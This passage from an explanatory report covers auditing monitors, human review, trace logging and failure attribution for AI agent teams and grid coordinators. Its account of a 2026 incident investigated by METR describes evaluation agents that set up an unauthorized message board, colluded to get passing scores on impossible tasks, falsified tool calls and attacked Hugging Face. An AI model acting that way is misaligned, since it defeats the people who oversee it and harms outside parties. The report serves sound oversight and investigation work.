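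The researchers collected 2,272 runs by agent teams working on mathematics, programming, and questions that required web searches and other tools. The teams succeeded in 1,158 runs. The other 1,114 runs failed, and each contained a decisive error, meaning a mistake that would have led to success if corrected. The researchers had deliberately inserted the error in more than half of the failed runs. In the rest, GPT-5.4 proposed and checked the error's location.

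Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,940 of the runs. It first learned from pairs of records that differed by one step, with one record ending just before the decisive error and the other including it. In a second stage, the researchers rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

On the 332 runs kept for testing, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 4 of the 169 successful runs (2.4%) and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of the 163 failing runs. The published scores imply that it raised some alarm in 129 of the failing runs and missed the other 34. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model tested, identified the exact step in 54% of failing runs but raised false alarms in 43% of successful ones. AgentForesight's combined score for finding the exact step was 66 out of 100 overall, but only 49 on questions that needed searches and tools.

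The evidence on how early the monitor warns is weaker. When it raised an alarm in a failing run, the step it identified as the error was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled one. That doesn't measure delay, because the monitor can raise an alarm at step 9 and correctly identify step 4. At best, it stops the team after the error and before the next step. Each check takes about one second on a high-end processor.

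A second test used failures from a separate collection, Who&When. AgentForesight scored 57.7% for naming the exact step and GPT-4.1 scored 38.1%. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, the two found about the same number of errors, and AgentForesight scored higher because it named the wrong step less often.

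Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has to run at every step, which adds a dependency to the system, and that nobody has tested it on robots with long tasks or on open-ended scientific research. Their set of successful runs also excluded any run with a tool error, even if the agents recovered from it. Three of the four false alarms came when a checking agent made a mistake and then corrected itself, so a live system with more of these recoveries may produce more false alarms.

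### The false-alarm problem

Half of the test runs failed, so nearly every alarm was real. Harmful decisions are much rarer in a working system. Suppose a coordinator makes 100,000 decisions a day and 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

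In general, if *h* of *N* decisions are harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction *c* of those and a fraction *f* of the others, then:

*share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (N − h)f)*

Raising *c* to 100% would add one true alarm a day but leave the 1,000 false ones. Operators usually gain more by reducing *f* or the number of harmless decisions the monitor examines.

A second check can reduce *f*. If it examines only the flagged decisions, is as accurate as the first monitor, and makes errors independently of it, it keeps 8.1 of the 9 true alarms and only 10 of the false ones. But if it shares the first monitor's data or model and repeats half of its mistakes, 500 false alarms remain.

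Narrowing the scope also helps. Suppose the operator monitors only orders that are hard to undo or affect more than 10% of the fleet. Perhaps 2,000 decisions a day meet that description, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones:

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor for everything | 9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second check, independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 |
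| Second check that repeats half the false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.9 |
| One monitor, narrower scope | 7.2 | 20 | 2.8 |

With either change, the monitor misses more harmful decisions. The narrower scope is reasonable only if fixed limits on power, speed and stored energy protect against the orders that the monitor no longer checks.

AgentForesight would face the same problem. If 10 of a company's 1,000 daily runs failed, AgentForesight would raise about 8 correct alarms and 23 false ones, based on its test results. The test included only 169 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 0.6% to 6%, or 6 to 59 false alarms a day.

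Operators can tolerate more false alarms when each one causes less disruption. A check that delays an order by two seconds can be wrong often, but one that halts a fleet can't. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements rank doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. An auditor should ask how often staff have disabled each monitor, and who can do so.

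Harmful decisions that the monitor misses are harder to count because they trigger no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged decisions would have only about a 1% chance of including the one harmful decision that the first arrangement misses each day. The auditor should instead replay old records with known harmful orders inserted and measure how many the monitor catches.

### When human approval works

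Many operators send flagged decisions to a human reviewer. This works if the decision can wait, the reviewer has information that the coordinator lacks, and rejecting the decision is safe. It can't work for batteries that must respond within three seconds. It also adds little if the reviewer sees only the coordinator's summary, which will look just as convincing when the data behind it are wrong.

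Staff also have to keep up. The number of people busy at any time is:

*staff needed = decisions per hour × minutes per decision / 60*

If the monitor raises about 1,000 alarms a day and each takes three minutes to handle, handling them all takes 50 hours of work a day, or about two people on duty around the clock. But if a quarter of the alarms arrive between six and seven in the evening, handling them within that hour takes 250 × 3 / 60 = 12.5 people.

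With 12 reviewers, the queue would grow for as long as alarms kept arriving at that rate. With 13, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about five minutes, assuming that alarms arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. With 16, the average wait falls to about 14 seconds. A team that is busy nearly all the time can be too slow even if it eventually reviews every alarm.

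On a bad day, alarms usually arrive together because they share a cause, as the San Francisco stoppage showed. The auditor should take the number of alarms in the busiest hour on record, raise it to the level that a shared failure would cause, and recalculate how many reviewers the operator needs. If 250 alarms an hour became 2,500, the operator would need at least 125 reviewers. It would do better to group alarms with the same cause, have one reviewer decide on each group, and set a safe default for any request that nobody answers in time.

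A reviewer who works fast may also be reviewing poorly. A person who sees more than 100 false alarms for every real one may start approving everything. The auditor can compare the time spent on each decision with the time needed to read it. The auditor can also insert known bad orders that the system will block even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers reject 30 of 50 such orders, human review stops 60% of the errors that reach it, and the operator should use that figure in its safety calculations.

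## Keeping records and finding the cause of a failure

If a harmful order gets past the checks and the reviewers, investigators have to work out what happened from the trace, the time-ordered record of what the coordinator and the units observed, decided, sent and did. Nobody can add a missing entry afterwards, so the auditor should test the trace before anything goes wrong, for example by picking a few past orders at random and trying to follow each one from the data behind it to its physical effect.

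### What to record for each decision

For one battery in the hypothetical plant, a usable trace of one order might contain:

| What to record | Entry for this order |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Charge of 6 kWh, 40 seconds old; street limit of 150 kW, two minutes old |
| Software version | Coordinator version 8.2, with that evening's settings |
| Alternatives considered | 5 kW for 45 minutes, rejected because the grid operator wanted a full hour |
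| Order | Number 52, sent at 17:59:30: deliver 3.75 kW from 18:00 to 19:00 |
| Receipt | Manufacturer's platform at 17:59:31; battery at 18:04 |
| Action | Battery starts at 18:04 and stops at 18:34 because it is too hot |
| Independent measurement | A separate meter records 1.9 kWh |

An investigator who had only the coordinator's log would credit the battery with the full 3.75 kilowatt-hours. The platform's receipt shows only that the order reached the manufacturer, though it could be mistaken for confirmation of that figure. The household's router was restarting, so the battery got the order four minutes late. It could have delivered at most 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and it delivered 1.9. If every record includes the order number, the investigator can match the "sent", "received" and "done" entries even when three companies hold the records.

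The measurement should come from a meter that the battery's software doesn't control, because a faulty battery may report the action it was supposed to take instead of the one it took. (Working out how much the grid gained also requires a baseline.)

For an AI agent, the version includes the exact model, its instructions and its tools, and the inputs include all the text it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these records help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had language models look for the step that caused each failure. Their best method that didn't rerun the system found 30% of these steps with the full trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Inputs can be recorded without rewriting the agents, as Chen and colleagues did by using separate software to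 copy each request to the model and each reply.

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping because it may include the alternatives the agent considered. But it is the model's own account, so investigators should compare it with what the agent did.

### Putting events in order

Suppose the battery's log shows that it stopped discharging at exactly 18:20:00, and the coordinator's log shows that it sent a stop order 50 milliseconds later. If the two clocks may differ by up to 200 milliseconds, an auditor can't tell from the timestamps alone whether the battery stopped by itself before the order was sent or stopped after it. The battery could have stopped anywhere from 250 milliseconds before the order to 150 milliseconds after it.

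Messages between the two can narrow the range, because no message arrives before its sender sends it. Suppose the coordinator had checked on the battery a few seconds earlier, and the logs show these times, in milliseconds after the same second:

- The coordinator sent the check at 0 by its own clock, and the battery received it at 150 by the battery's clock.
- The battery replied at 160 by its clock, and the coordinator received the reply at 50 by its own.

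The first message shows that the battery's clock was at most 150 milliseconds ahead, and the second shows that it was at least 110 milliseconds ahead. If the clocks didn't drift in the next few seconds, the battery stopped between 160 and 200 milliseconds before the coordinator sent the order, so something else stopped it.

Synchronising the clocks beforehand is easier. The Network Time Protocol, the usual method, can typically keep computers on the internet within tens of milliseconds of one another. The Precision Time Protocol can often keep them within a microsecond, but needs suitable network equipment. The trace should also include each clock's estimated error, since a timestamp printed to the millisecond may be wrong by a second. After the Iberian blackout, poorly synchronised clocks were one reason ENTSO-E's panel couldn't always establish the order of events.

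**Logical clocks** avoid the problem by counting events instead of measuring time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed the first version in 1978. In a later version, the vector clock, each program keeps one counter for itself and one for every other program. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches all its counters to every message it sends. The receiver compares its counters with the matching ones in the message and raises any that are lower to the same value.

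Suppose the coordinator sends the stop order with the counters (5, 2), meaning that this is the coordinator's fifth event and it has received information about the battery's first two. The battery stops with the counters (3, 4), so it has received information about only the coordinator's first three events. The order was the fifth, so it can't have caused the stop. If the battery had stopped at (5, 4), the order could have been the cause, though the counters wouldn't prove it.

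Vector clocks track only influence that travels in recorded messages. Two solar plants that affect each other through the grid's voltage will appear unrelated, so investigators need both kinds of clock. Vector clocks also take up space. With 8,000 batteries, every message would need 8,001 counters, so the operator may have to keep one counter for each manufacturer's platform instead.

### Protecting and storing the records

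An operator or an attacker may have a reason to edit the log after a failure. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and almost any change to the record produces a different code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)*

Changing one old record changes every later code. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should send the latest code to the auditor every hour or so. If anyone later changes the records behind that code, the recalculated code won't match the auditor's copy.

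A hash chain can't show that a record was true when it was written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work and found that at least 96 contained tool calls the agents had falsified. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries unchanged. To expose them, investigators need a second record from equipment the agents can't reach, such as a separate log of network traffic.

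Storage also limits what operators can keep. If 10,000 batteries each report once a minute, they produce 14.4 million reports a day, and a single AI agent's transcript can be as long as a shelf of books. Operators can keep the full trace of every large order, every order that a check blocked or a person overrode, and every error, plus a random sample of routine decisions. But if four programs handle each order and each independently keeps a random 1%, only one order in 100 million will have a complete trace. The programs should all choose by order number so that they keep the same orders.

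A sample can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 50 routine orders, a 1% sample has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. It is safer to keep all records for a few weeks before discarding most of them, and to give staff a way to stop the deletion at once after an incident.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail for people to identify risks and monitor how the system runs. Both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specifically require a grid operator to log the age of each input, for example. Six months can also be too short, because a setting changed in January may do no harm until a heat wave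 in August.

### An investigation, step by step

Suppose the order in the previous section, which was calculated without readings from 1,600 batteries, had gone out unchecked. On the street with 45 of the other batteries, the transformer would have carried 166 kilowatts, above its limit of 150, and at 18:41 its protection would have cut power to the homes.

The investigators should first preserve the records. Some devices overwrite their logs within hours, and a restart or software update can erase the state needed to explain the failure. They copy the logs from the coordinator, the platforms, the batteries and the transformer, calculate a hash of each copy and note who handled it. The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of a serious incident's causes.

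Next, the auditors combine the records into one timeline, noting each entry's source and error range. They should keep entries that contradict each other, because a disagreement between two logs may be the best clue. In this case, the coordinator recorded zero output from the 1,600 batteries while their meters showed full output.

The team then proposes several causes and writes down what the records would show if each were true. The coordinator may have misread missing data, the street's limit may never have reached the coordinator, or the transformer may have been weaker than its rating. If the transformer was weak, it should have run hot on earlier evenings too. Writing these predictions down before checking the records makes it harder to fit the evidence to a favourite theory.

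To test the proposed causes, engineers replay the evening in a simulator with the original software and inputs. The first replay should change nothing. If the overload doesn't recur, the simulator or the records lack something important. After that, each replay changes one thing:

- If the coordinator keeps using each battery's last reading, it sees no shortfall and sends no new order, and the transformer carries about 124 kilowatts.
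- If the coordinator still counts the missing readings as zero but obeys the street's limit, the order goes out and the transformer stays at 150 kilowatts.

Either change would have prevented this overload, but the street limit is the better repair because it would also have worked if the 1,600 batteries really had stopped. In that case, with the first repair, the coordinator would have kept counting 6 megawatts that no longer existed. Once it detected the loss, it would have raised the other batteries' output and overloaded the street anyway. The investigators should therefore test a repair on variations of the event as well as on the event itself, and on ordinary evenings to see whether it causes new problems.

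Replays involving AI agents have to be run many times because the agents' choices vary between runs. If the original setup fails in 16 of 20 runs and the changed one fails in 4 of 20, the change very probably matters. The operator also has to keep the exact model available, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn it.

### Finding the AI agent and step responsible

Reading the traces of agent teams by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 agent systems working on questions that require research on the web or in files. Software assembled 126 of the systems for particular questions. People designed the other, Magentic-One, whose logs ran to as many as 130 steps.

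As with AgentForesight, the task is to find the decisive error in each run. If a run has several, the earliest one counts. Three experts labelled the failures in about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the logs whole, one step at a time, or in halves to narrow the search. It named the agent most accurately when given the whole log (53.5% on average) and the step most accurately when given one step at a time (14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing). On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the right step. They were more useful over many failures, because all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. An auditor could use such a method to decide which agent to examine first, but not to explain a particular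 accident.

Later methods do much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed one. A language model then reads only those steps and the ones directly connected to them. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to find the cause of a failure, combining evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it. Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system with changes to test suspected causes.

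| Method | Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DuoTrace with an existing method, CORRECT | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Full trace and reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Only the first two rows cover the same failures, and their averages are calculated differently. The 2025 figures give the two types of system equal weight, while the DuoTrace figures weight them by number of failures. With the same weighting as DuoTrace, the best 2025 step accuracy would be about 16%, so DuoTrace's improvement is still large. But on the hand-built system, DuoTrace found the right step only 31% of the time.

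High scores may also come from clues that a real failure wouldn't leave. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators inserted errors into the runs. In two of its agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found 95 to 100% of the errors. It couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, which is how a person would recognise most mistakes. In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

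Xu and Gao found a related problem in the collection that Zhang and colleagues built for their monitor, AgentForesight. A classifier that read only the current step scored 50.3% overall, the same as GPT-4.1. But the classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Xu and Gao didn't test AgentForesight itself, but their result is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the monitor's scores on natural failures alone.

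As a further check, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) suggests comparing each method with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step as the cause of the failure. If a method does no better than the best of these rules, its results don't show that reading the trace helped.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They didn't take payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

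They worked from a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and from the set of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, many of them split into hundreds of pieces. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning and often ran to millions of words or word fragments each.

METR didn't have most of these transcripts at first. OpenAI had supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for agents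 that had used the board.

With the larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. (The categories in its appendix add up to 101, so one count must be slightly off.) Finding 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 95% to nearly 100%. METR estimates that it had the right agents for well over 95% of the board's activity but, because many transcripts had gaps, records of only a little over 90% of it. Any auditor who receives a selection of records can use the same test.

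The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as in a reply from a website. When METR hid known times and estimated them again, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test mostly covered stretches with many known times. Where known times were sparse, estimates could be hours off, the worst by about nine.

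Nobody could have read all this in six days, so METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in credits. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, including deception, tampering with records and attempts to warn people. Staff checked selected passages but had no time to read some of the analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls.

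GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught a lie. An auditor in the same position could give a sample of the work to a model from another company and compare the answers.

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. One agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of that work. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group.

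About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR could reconstruct this only by tracing which agents had written and read each message. A search for one decisive step in one transcript would have missed most of it.

METR's findings cover the period up to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's planned repairs and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so METR couldn't run experiments on it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though METR says no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its editing decisions, but it stands by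 its findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

### One cause or many

People who investigate accidents often argue that failures of large systems have no single cause. The overloaded street supports this view, because either of two changes would have prevented the overload. Research on AI agents also supports it. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 3 and a reviewing agent fails to notice at step 5. Under the Who&When rule, the cause is step 3, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame step 5, because the reviewer was responsible for catching the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records several people's answers, with their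 reasons, instead of a single label.

If a report lists every condition that might have contributed to a failure, nobody can tell what to repair. An operator that ignored an obvious fault can also escape blame because the fault is listed as one of twenty "contributing factors". Investigators can avoid this by including a condition only if changing it in a replay prevents the failure or makes it less likely. Where no replay is possible, they can include a condition if they state what other evidence supports it. For each condition, they should then name the organisation able to change it, set a deadline, and specify the test that will show whether the change worked.

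In the OpenAI incident, the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for shortcuts, and the shared board let them look together. The people who maintain the evaluation can remove the impossible tasks, while the people who run the computing systems have to isolate the agents. Both repairs are needed because removing the tasks would not stop agents from cooperating on some other goal.
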